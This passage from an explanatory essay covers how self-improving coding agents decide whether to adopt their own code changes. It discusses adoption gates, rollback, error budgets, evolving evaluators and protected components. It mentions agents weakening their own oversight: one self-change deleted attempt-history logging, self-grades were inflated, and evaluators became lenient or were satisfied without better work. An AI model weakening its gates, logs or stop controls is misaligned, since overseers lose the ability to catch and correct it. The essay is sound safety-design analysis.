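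The rise in token use is clearer. Version 0.1.5 came out a day after version 0.1.4 and solved the same 26 per cent of tasks, but used 52 per cent more tokens. It included rewritten search tools and a new way of presenting tool results to the model. These changes had passed all the project's automatic checks, which included more than 300 unit tests but never ran the agent on representative tasks. Ben Sghaier and colleagues think the project probably omitted such runs because they are expensive.

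According to the study, users who see an agent get worse after an update usually blame the model. Running the old and new core code with the same model is the direct way to check whether the code is the cause. The study covers one agent, one model and 50 tasks, so its figures may not apply elsewhere, but it shows that a newer version isn't necessarily better.

### The commit behind the exactly-once rule

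The agent that wants to replace its strict edit tool has a log full of refused edits, so the exactly-once rule looks like a nuisance. But suppose the project's history records why the rule exists. An earlier edit tool replaced the first match whenever the old text occurred more than once. It changed a port number in the wrong section of a settings file, and a programmer spent a day tracing the failure. The programmer then added the rule and described the incident in the commit message.

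This record is strong evidence against the guessing tool, which would again silently pick one of several possible passages, but not against the tolerant tool, which accepts only a unique match.

Repeating the incident wouldn't have led to the same verdict, because the settings file contained two exact matches and the guessing tool still refuses to edit in that case. It guesses only when there is no exact match. Someone has to read the reason for the rule and see that it applies equally to two rough matches.

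Agents can also record reasons for their own changes. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) mentions two systems, Agentic Harness Engineering and HarnessX, that record the reason for each change and its expected effect, then check the change against later runs. A prediction that the guessing tool will reduce refusals would come true even if the change was a bad one, so the record should also name a result that would count against the change, such as an edit to a line the request didn't cover.

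### Repeating past failures

Tasks that an agent has failed are useful tests because each has exposed a weakness in at least one version. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-improving agent that keeps a pool of every task any of its versions has failed. It gives these tasks extra weight when it picks a version's next task. This doesn't increase the number of tests run, because the version would have attempted some task anyway.

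The pool also makes it more likely that two versions have attempted the same task, so the agent can compare a failed attempt with a successful one. It can also compare two failures by the same version. Suppose each failed task depends on ten parts of the core code, and the two tasks share three parts. If both failures have the same cause, it must be in one of those three parts.

With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as its model, the system's score on Polyglot rose from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. It's unclear how much of this gain came from the pool, because the system also changed how agents diagnose failures. Tasks from the pool are also harder than average, so a version tested mostly on them may look worse than one tested on a random selection.

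To repeat a failure exactly, developers need the original files, the request and the versions of the tools and libraries involved. Zhou and colleagues point out that changing environments limit how much old evidence developers can rerun. The model may also respond differently the second time. For a fault in the edit tool, it is therefore better to save the exact strings the model sent and replay them to the tool without the model.

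### Checks made from past fixes

Replaying a failure tests one case, but a rule based on the repair can search for the same mistake everywhere. *Reels-RSI* (Lin, 2026) describes an agent that makes short explainer videos by writing programs, which a renderer turns into frames. In one video, specks of chalk dust appeared too early. The animation command draws its starting state as soon as the video is built, so anything that starts visible and later fades out can appear from the first frame. Adding one property to the command fixes this.

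Lin turned the fix into a rule, a short program that scans the source code for such commands. Each rule comes with at least one example of the fault and one of acceptable code. The system accepts a new rule only if it flags the faulty example and passes the acceptable one, and a person must also approve it.

Lin then ran the rule over 23 videos. It found four instances of the fault in two videos that predated the system, both of which a person had reviewed without noticing anything wrong. It found none in the 21 later videos, but that doesn't show the rule had prevented any, because the same model broke none of the thirteen rules when it made eight videos with all of them switched off. A weaker model broke the rules 30 times in four videos made without them and five times in four videos made with them.

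Across the eight videos, one rule raised a single false alarm, about a map that displayed correctly. Lin narrowed the rule and added the map code to its examples of acceptable code. Each mistake a rule makes can improve its tests in this way.

Written advice was less reliable. In another experiment, the agent added its own lessons to its notes without human approval. Over 24 videos, the notes grew from 3 lessons to 51, including four conflicting narration speeds. Videos made with the notes needed slightly fewer rounds of checking than videos made without them, but the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. The number of rounds also didn't fall as the notes grew.

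Only one of the thirteen rules came from a lesson learned during the study. The other twelve came from an earlier checker, so the study is weak evidence that an agent can keep producing good rules. Lin cites a larger example, KNighter, which creates static analysers from past fixes to the Linux kernel and tests each one on the code before and after the fix. It found 92 bugs that had long gone unnoticed.

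A rule can classify two examples correctly and still miss other faulty tools. A rule based on the port-number incident would have to flag the old edit tool and pass the strict one. A rule that flags any tool that doesn't count exact matches does both, but it also passes the guessing tool, which counts exact matches before it guesses. A rule that flags any tool able to choose among several matches would catch the guessing tool. Testing shows the difference between these two rules only if the faulty examples include the guessing tool.

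### Judging an agent by its descendants

In the 1,000-task example, the guessing tool raised the agent's score, but later versions of the agent could inherit the tool's misplaced edits. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent's benchmark score is generally a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a parent from its archive partly by that score.

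Their alternative looks at an agent's clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. They define the "clade-metaproductivity" of an agent *a* as

CMP(*a*) = E[ *U*(the agent selected from *a*'s clade when the search ends) ],

where *U* is the share of tasks that an agent solves, and the average covers the different ways the search could continue. Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew these values exactly could act as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs cost nothing and that every self-change costs the same. Nobody can know the exact values, because they depend on agents that don't exist yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore estimates them from the results so far:

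estimated CMP(*a*) = tests passed by *a*'s clade / tests attempted by *a*'s clade.

Suppose agent X passes 30 of 60 tests, and its two children pass 20 of 60 each. Agent Y passes 24 of 60, but its two children pass 33 of 60 each. Pooling each agent's results with its children's gives an estimate of 70/180 (39 per cent) for X and 90/180 (50 per cent) for Y. A search guided by the agents' own scores would build on X, while a search guided by this estimate would usually build on Y.

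To choose which agent to build on, the system draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its estimate and picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wide when a clade has few results, so little-tested agents can still be chosen. The system tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a weak one. It adds a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents.

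Wang and colleagues compared their system with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, a self-improving coding agent that always builds on its best version. The table shows how strongly the measure each system uses to choose parents correlated with the best score among an agent's descendants. Agents with more test results count more in these correlations.

| System | Correlation, SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Correlation, Polyglot | Final agent, SWE-bench | Final agent, Polyglot |
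|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 | 56.7% | 30.5% |

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers left the branch with the best descendant out of the clade estimate. Without the weighting, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller, at 0.51 against 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The final scores are also close, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine ahead of the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks out of 60. It used less than half the processor time on SWE-bench, but some of that reduction came from running tests and self-changes in parallel.

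A longer search gives better evidence that the changes were useful. It raised the agent's score on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search hadn't used, the final agent solved 40.1 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for the starting agent. The final agent also did well when the researchers replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, but they didn't report the starting agent's score with GPT-5, so the agent's changes to itself may not be the reason.

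*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) also compared this kind of selection with selection by the parent's score. Over two models and two benchmarks, with twelve runs each, the former produced better final agents by 0.9 to 3.6 points. Some of the difference may be explained by the number of new agents tried per run. The former tried 144 or 176, while the latter used most of its budget on calibration and then tried only 24.

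### A late verdict

Judging a change by its results takes time. A new agent has no descendants or test results, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine starts it at an average of one half, regardless of what the change contains. Early results can also be misleading, because easy tasks finish first when tests run in parallel. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tasks, after which their success rates dropped quickly. This bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests.

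Darzi and colleagues tried to judge changes earlier by predicting each change's value from its text and its parent's score. The predictions correlated only weakly with measured results (rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.34). The final agents still scored slightly higher than those from the Huxley-Gödel method in all four comparisons. The largest lead on the easier benchmark, HumanEval+, was 1.9 points, and its confidence interval included zero.

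A late verdict is acceptable in a search, where bad agents only waste computing time. It is much less useful for deciding whether to adopt a change, because the agent would have to build on the change before anyone knew whether it was good. The clade measure can also credit the wrong agent, because a parent's estimate goes up even when its child succeeds by removing the parent's fault.

### Undoing a change

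An older method by Schmidhuber, the success-story algorithm, adopts changes immediately and later undoes those that haven't increased the rate of reward. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* describes how the algorithm stores the earlier values on a stack so it can restore them. At each review, the average reward per hour since each surviving change must be higher than the average since the previous surviving change.

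Suppose an agent has earned 900 points in 300 hours, or 3.0 an hour. It changed itself at hour 100 and has earned 3.5 an hour since. It changed itself again at hour 200 and has earned 3.2 an hour since. The algorithm undoes the change at hour 200 and keeps the one at hour 100. According to *Goedel Machines*, the algorithm evaluates a change partly by how well it prepares the way for later ones. But the rate since hour 200 might be lower because the tasks became harder, in which case the algorithm has undone a good change.

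A program outside the agent can easily restore old code, even when the agent's main loop is broken. Removing one change from the middle of the history is riskier than returning to an earlier version, because later changes may depend on the one removed. For example, if another tool now relies on the edit tool accepting text without spaces, restoring the edit tool's earlier, strict version could break that other tool.

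Restoring the code doesn't reverse what the agent did while the faulty code was running. Even with the strict edit tool back in place, the user's tests stop after 30 seconds because the wrong timeout is still in the user's file. Emails and payments can't be recalled either, and the agent's notes may still contain lessons drawn from the faulty runs. So after a rollback, someone has to list and check what the agent did under the bad version.

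### What the record leaves out

A good record with one model may not predict good results with another. A rule that stopped a weak model's mistakes may only slow a stronger one, as the unused video rules suggest. Core code that worked for a year because the model always copied whitespace exactly may fail when a new model doesn't. New libraries and new kinds of task can also make past results less reliable, so developers should record the model and software versions behind each result and repeat important tests when any of them changes.

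The record also contains mainly the changes people kept and the faults they noticed. If the earlier edit tool misplaced twenty edits and someone traced only one, the history describes a single incident. Rejected candidates often leave no commit, so an agent may propose the same guessing tool every month. *HarnessForge* (2026) describes a system that saves earlier versions of its core code with their scores and diagnoses, and consults them before making an edit. But it favours versions with a good balance of performance and cost, which could leave out some of the most instructive failures. A gate should also keep rejected candidates, with the reason for each rejection.

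An agent that can edit its history can weaken this evidence unintentionally. Wang and colleagues print part of a self-change they found interesting because it lets an agent refine its work repeatedly. The same change deletes the code that saved a history of every attempt and logs only the final test results. The history is therefore safest in an append-only store, like the ledger of Ouroboros's benchmark runs. An agent's notes can also be wrong from the start, as the inflated self-grades in the database experiment were.

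## Combining the signals into a decision to adopt a change

Restoring an old version after a bad change can leave damage behind, so it is better to reject the change before the agent starts using it. The adoption gate decides whether to accept or reject each change. It runs the checks in some order, and it needs rules for how much each result counts and what to do when results conflict.

### A gate for the edit tool

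The gate starts by copying the candidate to a place where the agent can't alter it. It then runs the cheap checks, because every candidate they reject saves the cost of an expensive one. Running check *A* before check *B* costs less on average if

cost of *A* / share of candidates *A* rejects < cost of *B* / share of candidates *B* rejects.

Suppose a build takes 1 minute and rejects 20 per cent of candidates, while a benchmark takes 600 minutes and rejects 40 per cent. The same candidates survive in either order, but starting with the build takes an average of 1 + 0.8 × 600 = 481 minutes per candidate, while starting with the benchmark takes 600 + 0.6 × 1 = 600.6 minutes.

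A check should be able to veto a candidate change only if its rejections are rarely wrong, as with a failed build, or if it enforces a user's constraint, which no gain elsewhere should outweigh. Scanner alerts should prompt a closer look instead, because most of them are false when faults are rare. Each extra veto also rejects some correct changes. Five independent vetoes that each wrongly reject 5 per cent of correct changes would together reject 23 per cent.

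The table shows how the edit tool that guesses would do on each check.

| Check | Power | Result for the guessing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Build and type check | Veto | Passes |
| Search for new exemptions and edits to protected files | Veto | Finds none |
| Security scan | Prompts a closer look | No new alert |
| Tests the agent can see | Veto | Passes all four |
| Hidden tests, including the metamorphic test | Veto | Fails |
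| Replay of last week's 2,000 edit requests | Prompts a closer look | 190 new edits for a person to read |
| Review by another model | Prompts a closer look | May well approve |
| Benchmark against the old version | Veto if the score falls | Score rises by about 2.5 points |

The hidden tests stop the change, because one of them adds a near-identical line above the line the model asked to edit. Without that test, the tool would be adopted unless a person reading the 190 edits noticed one in the wrong place. The agent would then spoil about 5 tasks in 1,000 and use the faulty tool to write its next candidates. A larger benchmark wouldn't prevent this, because the tool does raise the average score and more tasks would only make the gain clearer.

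The tolerant tool that accepts only a unique match would pass these hidden tests but break the original contract. If the users want it, they should first change the contract as a separate decision. If the candidate could include a new version of the rule it breaks, the agent would be choosing the standard for its own change.

Results can also conflict, as when a model reviewer objects to a change that has passed every test. The gate can then prompt the reviewer for an input on which the change should fail, and run the change on it. If the change fails, that input becomes a new test and a good reason to reject the change. If it doesn't, the gate records the objection and decides based on the other checks. Averaging the verdicts would be worse, because a good benchmark score could cancel out a broken constraint.

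Sometimes a check doesn't finish, for example because a test server crashes or a reviewer times out. If the adoption gate counted an unfinished check as a pass, a change that broke the check would get through more easily than one that failed it. The verifier of HexaAnything, a robot-controlling agent that Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built, can therefore return "insufficient evidence" or "blocked" as well as pass or fail. An adoption gate shouldn't count either of those first two results as a pass. It can repeat a check that didn't finish, but it shouldn't keep repeating one that failed, because a faulty change that passes a test 30 per cent of the time by chance has an 83 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

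### How Ouroboros commits a change to itself

In August 2026, Razzhigaev and colleagues described in detail a gate that Ouroboros, a self-improving agent, uses every day. The owner first chooses how much the agent may change. In *light* mode, Ouroboros can't edit its own repository. In *advanced* mode, it can edit ordinary code but not the files that govern its behaviour. In *pro* mode, it can edit those protected files too, subject to review.

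A change then goes through these steps:

1. The agent stages the change, which means marking the exact edits it wants to commit.
2. Ordinary code, with no model involved, runs preliminary checks on the version number, the handling of data boundaries and the size of the code.
3. The program computes a fingerprint of the staged edits, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters the text.
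4. A panel of models reviews the edits against the agent's constitution, a document of numbered principles. The panel can block the commit, and if too few reviewers respond, the program can't record a clean pass.
5. If the owner has selected the *max* context setting, another reviewer considers the effect on the whole repository, including its prompts and the connections between its parts. The *low* setting skips this step.
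6. The program computes the fingerprint again and abandons the commit if it has changed.
7. The committed code becomes the code that runs later tasks.

In Ouroboros, any new edit cancels the earlier review, so the agent can't get approval for a harmless version and then commit a different one. Helper agents can work on separate copies of the code, but only the parent agent can commit. Before committing, the parent checks where each patch came from and whether it touches protected files.

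A separate launcher starts and supervises the agent and handles the emergency stop. It is outside the repository that the agent edits, so a change that breaks the agent's main loop doesn't also disable the emergency stop. Restoring a version that has already passed review doesn't require another review, so recovery is quick.

The fingerprints guarantee that the program commits the text the panel read, but they can't show that the text is right. Catching errors depends mostly on the panel, and Razzhigaev and colleagues admit that "LLM reviewers can share blind spots with the agent". If the panel had the same blind spots as the author, its approval would add no evidence, as in the earlier count of 1,000 changes. In the public deployment, called Hope, the agent had made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself by August, and the review had recently blocked 63.5 per cent of attempts. But nobody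 has reported how many of the blocked or approved changes were faulty.

The guessing edit tool would probably pass the preliminary checks, and the panel might well approve it as a small change with a sensible purpose.

### How faults accumulate

Even a good gate lets some faults through, and an agent that changes itself often will collect them. If each adopted change has a 2 per cent chance of being faulty and the chances are independent, the probability that 80 changes include at least one fault is

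1 − 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 80 per cent.

The expected number of faults is 1.6. Hope averages nearly seven commits a day, so it makes 80 in about twelve days.

Real faults are unlikely to be independent. If most of them come from a few bad weeks, the chance of at least one is lower, although the expected number is the same. But one fault can also cause others. An agent that adopts the guessing tool may misplace lines in its later candidates, which raises their chance of being faulty above 2 per cent.

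Finding and removing faults after adoption also helps. Suppose each fault survives for an average of ten further changes before someone removes it. The agent then has an average of 0.2 faults at any time, instead of accumulating 1.6 after 80 changes. This supports monitoring and quick rollback, except where a fault can do irreversible harm before anyone notices.

The gate could also be stricter. Keeping each change's chance of a fault below 5/80 per cent, or 1 in 1,600, keeps the chance of any fault over 80 changes below 5 per cent. The changes need not be independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. But setting the limit this way requires knowing in advance how many changes the agent will make.

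### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an error budget that can cover an unlimited number of changes. It uses a statistical test in place of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. An error means adopting a change that lowers the agent's expected score or leaves it unchanged.

Let δ be the total risk that the users will accept, such as 5 per cent. The gate allows attempt number *k* a risk of

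αₖ = δ / (*k*(*k* + 1)).

The first attempt gets 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent and the tenth 0.045 per cent. The total never exceeds δ, however many attempts there are, so the chance of ever making an error is at most 5 per cent.

The agent may use any method to find a promising candidate. The gate then fixes the choice of candidate, current version, score and test, and reserves part of the risk budget for that attempt, before looking at any new results. It compares the two versions on fresh tasks and adopts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough. Failed and interrupted attempts still use up their share of the budget, because otherwise an agent could restart the test until it got a lucky result.

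One form of the test works like a series of bets. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fixed fraction of it, say half, that the new version will do better on the next task. The stake then grows by half if only the new version solves the task, halves if only the old version does, and stays the same if they tie. If the new version is no better on average, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The gate can therefore check the stake after every task without increasing that chance.

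The same improvement could pass as the first proposal but fail as the tenth, because the tenth attempt requires a larger stake. On the first attempt, the stake has to reach 1/0.025 = 40. If the new version has lost one comparison, it needs 11 wins, since 1.5¹¹ × 0.5 is about 43. On the tenth attempt, the stake has to reach 2,200, which takes 21 wins if the new version has lost one comparison.

Wu and colleagues calculate how much this can reduce the chance of accepting a small improvement. Suppose the new version wins 55 per cent of comparisons and loses the rest, and the gate can make at most 512 comparisons. A version of their test would accept the improvement 28.7 per cent of the time at a risk of 5 per cent, but only 4.6 per cent of the time at the risk level set for the tenth attempt. Even the best possible test would accept it at most 14.6 per cent of the time at that level.

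They also tried the gate on a program that repeatedly adjusted a setting for numerical integration, using 2,000 runs of 40 rounds of proposals each. A quick screening on eight comparisons let through at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of runs. The gate with the error budget let through none in any run, and the final success rate rose from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but it used about 8.9 times as many comparisons. Testing each promising change at a fixed 5 per cent risk, with no shared budget, also let through none and used slightly fewer comparisons than the gate. When the program had to meet a stricter accuracy target, quick screening alone let through no useless or harmful changes, so the extra testing had no benefit.

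Results from simulated changes were less favourable to the budget. It reduced the share of runs with any error from 3.35–3.95 per cent to 0.15–0.20 per cent, but nearly all the errors it avoided were acceptances of changes with no effect. Final performance was also lower in all four settings. In one, the gate accepted 5.03 useful changes per run instead of 5.36. A strict budget makes most sense when a false acceptance would do serious harm, as it can in core code.

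The budget also doesn't protect users from a badly chosen score. The guessing edit tool raises the average number of tasks solved, so with enough tasks the test would correctly certify it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that careful accounting can't fix a badly specified objective. Hidden tests and constraints have to catch that kind of fault.

An agent can't keep improving indefinitely under such a budget unless its evidence keeps getting stronger. Wu and colleagues prove that if each attempt needs fresh evidence and the strength of that evidence has a fixed limit, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, even over an endless run. Starting a new budget would allow more changes, but the original guarantee would no longer hold.

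*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* extends this gate to a coding agent and allows it to hold a change or report that it has found no solution. The paper's live coding experiments omit the gate because it takes too long to run, and the combined system has not been proved safe. Zhou and colleagues describe a trade-off that also applies to simpler gates. Adopting a change early lets the agent use fresh feedback but relies on incomplete evidence, and waiting for broader validation delays any benefit.

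### Should the evaluator change too?

Wu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the score keeps the same meaning throughout. But a fixed evaluator stops distinguishing between candidates once nearly all of them satisfy it. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote scientific papers and a fixed model reviewer judged them. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, so its decisions could no longer separate better writers from worse ones.

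If the agent and its evaluator can both change freely, the agent's score may rise only because the evaluator has become more lenient.

To avoid both problems, the Red Queen Gödel Machine divides its search into periods called epochs. During an epoch, the same evaluator judges every agent. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and scores them on an anchor, a held-out set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewing, the anchor consists of real decisions to accept or reject papers. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it scores higher on the anchor.

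The comparison is deliberately cautious. An evaluator that has been right *S* times and wrong *F* times gets a score equal to

the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution,

which is a low estimate of its true accuracy. A newcomer that has been right 9 times out of 9 scores 0.74, while an evaluator that has been right 90 times out of 100 scores about 0.84. The newcomer therefore can't take over on the strength of a short lucky run.

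When a rival evaluator takes over, the system keeps results from executable tests but erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because those scores reflect a standard that no longer applies. In a comparison run that kept the old scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement, so the new evaluator had little influence. The system rescores old agents only when the search returns to them. It also doubles the interval between possible replacements each time, which keeps the amount of rescoring in proportion to the length of the search.

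The main comparison was with a system that searches the same way but never changes its evaluators. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, the Red Queen system used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens and passed 71.7 per cent of held-out tasks, against 69.9 per cent for the other system. That lead is about three tasks out of 166, so the token saving is more impressive than the score. On DeepSWE, a harder coding benchmark, the Red Queen system passed 23 tasks (82.1 per cent) and the other system passed 21 (75.0 per cent).

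The results for mathematical proofs were mixed. Each system wrote proofs for 20 Olympiad problems, and three automated graders scored them out of 7.

| Proof writer | Search tokens | Mean score | Proofs with full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built system | None | 4.07 | 55.0% |
| Fixed evaluator | 21.5 million | 3.73 | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, shorter search | 37.9 million | 3.73 | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, longer search | 88.0 million | 4.33 | 48.3% |

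The longer search produced the highest average, but the hand-built system wrote more complete proofs. One of the three graders had evolved alongside the Red Queen prover. Without that grader, the longer search averaged 4.03 and the hand-built system 4.08. With only 20 problems, most of these differences could be due to chance.

The largest gain was in writing papers. Four automated reviewers accepted an average of 38.8 per cent of the Red Queen system's papers and 21.8 per cent of those from the system with fixed evaluators, though the two systems ran searches of about the same size. The gap is similar without the one reviewer that evolved within the Red Queen system (42.0 per cent against 25.7). No person judged the papers, so the Red Queen system may have become better at satisfying automated reviewers without producing better research.

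Changing the evaluator corrected one known bias. A reviewer from the fixed system accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. When the Red Queen system replaced a reviewer, it collected the AI-written papers that reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates, but it was 80 per cent accurate on the anchor's human-written papers, compared with 88 per cent for the fixed system's reviewer. On DeepSWE, the winning code reviewer had to support each rejection with a specific call on which the patch would fail. A gate can require the same when a reviewer disagrees with the tests.

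Iacob and colleagues say that the anchor limits what the method can achieve. Evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and even a good anchor confines them to the distinctions it contains. In the edit tool's case, a reviewer could improve steadily on an anchor of accepted and rejected patches and still approve the guessing tool, if none of the patches involved near-identical lines. In a blog post about the work, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues add that the results are early and come from short searches.

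The Red Queen system still relies on a fixed standard, but has moved it from the evaluator to the anchor and the rule for comparing evaluators. The operators of an adoption gate could similarly replace hidden tests and reviewers at set times, check each replacement against a permanent collection of changes known to be good or faulty, and then retest the current agent before comparing it with new candidates.

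### What should the agent be unable to change?

All these systems keep some parts outside the agent's control, but the protected parts differ. Wu and colleagues protect the evaluator, access to the confirmation data, the test and the record of the budget. Agents in the Red Queen system can edit almost everything in their workspace, including the part that proposes changes, but not the code that scores them and runs the search. Ouroboros can't alter its launcher, its spending limit or the core of its constitution. However, the repository it edits includes its review logic, and in *pro* mode it can change protected files if the changes pass review.

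The argument for protecting the gate is that one bad change to it can affect every later decision. Suppose the agent simplifies its review program and accidentally makes an empty response count as approval. Once the old gate accepts this change, any later candidate that makes the reviewers return nothing will also pass, and so will a attempted repair that makes the gate worse. If a fault in an ordinary tool affects the next candidate, the gate can still reject that candidate, but a fault in the gate itself removes that protection.

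Protecting files isn't enough if the agent can choose its own models. Without any change to core code, switching providers can change how readily the agent refuses requests, how much it can do unaided and how easily outsiders can manipulate it. Ouroboros therefore treats a change of model as an audited configuration change and records the model setting with each reviewed edit.

There are also good reasons to leave the agent some ability to change the gate. The people who write the gate make mistakes too, and the agent may be the first to find them. When Hope's reviews of its own code kept stopping because they included too much text, Hope diagnosed the problem and replaced the routine that selected the text. If Hope had been barred from changing any part of the review process, the fault would have remained until a person dealt with it. A fixed gate can also become outdated as models and tasks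 change. Liu and van der Schaar make a similar objection to learning loops that people design once and never revise.

Letting the agent propose changes to the gate but not install them can meet both concerns. People can run the proposed gate on stored candidates whose faults they know, and compare its false acceptances and false rejections with those of the current gate. The proposed gate should still reject the guessing edit tool, for example, and accept the tolerant one if the users have approved inexact edits. These comparisons take people's time, which is a reason to keep the protected part small.

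The case for absolute protection is strongest for the emergency stop, the spending limit, the hidden tests and the record of past attempts. An agent rarely needs to edit these to improve its work, and a mistake in one could prevent people from noticing or ending the harm. The case is much weaker for the tests the agent can see and the prompts it uses to criticise its own drafts. If it damages those, it will write worse candidates, but each candidate must still pass the hidden tests before it replaces the running agent.
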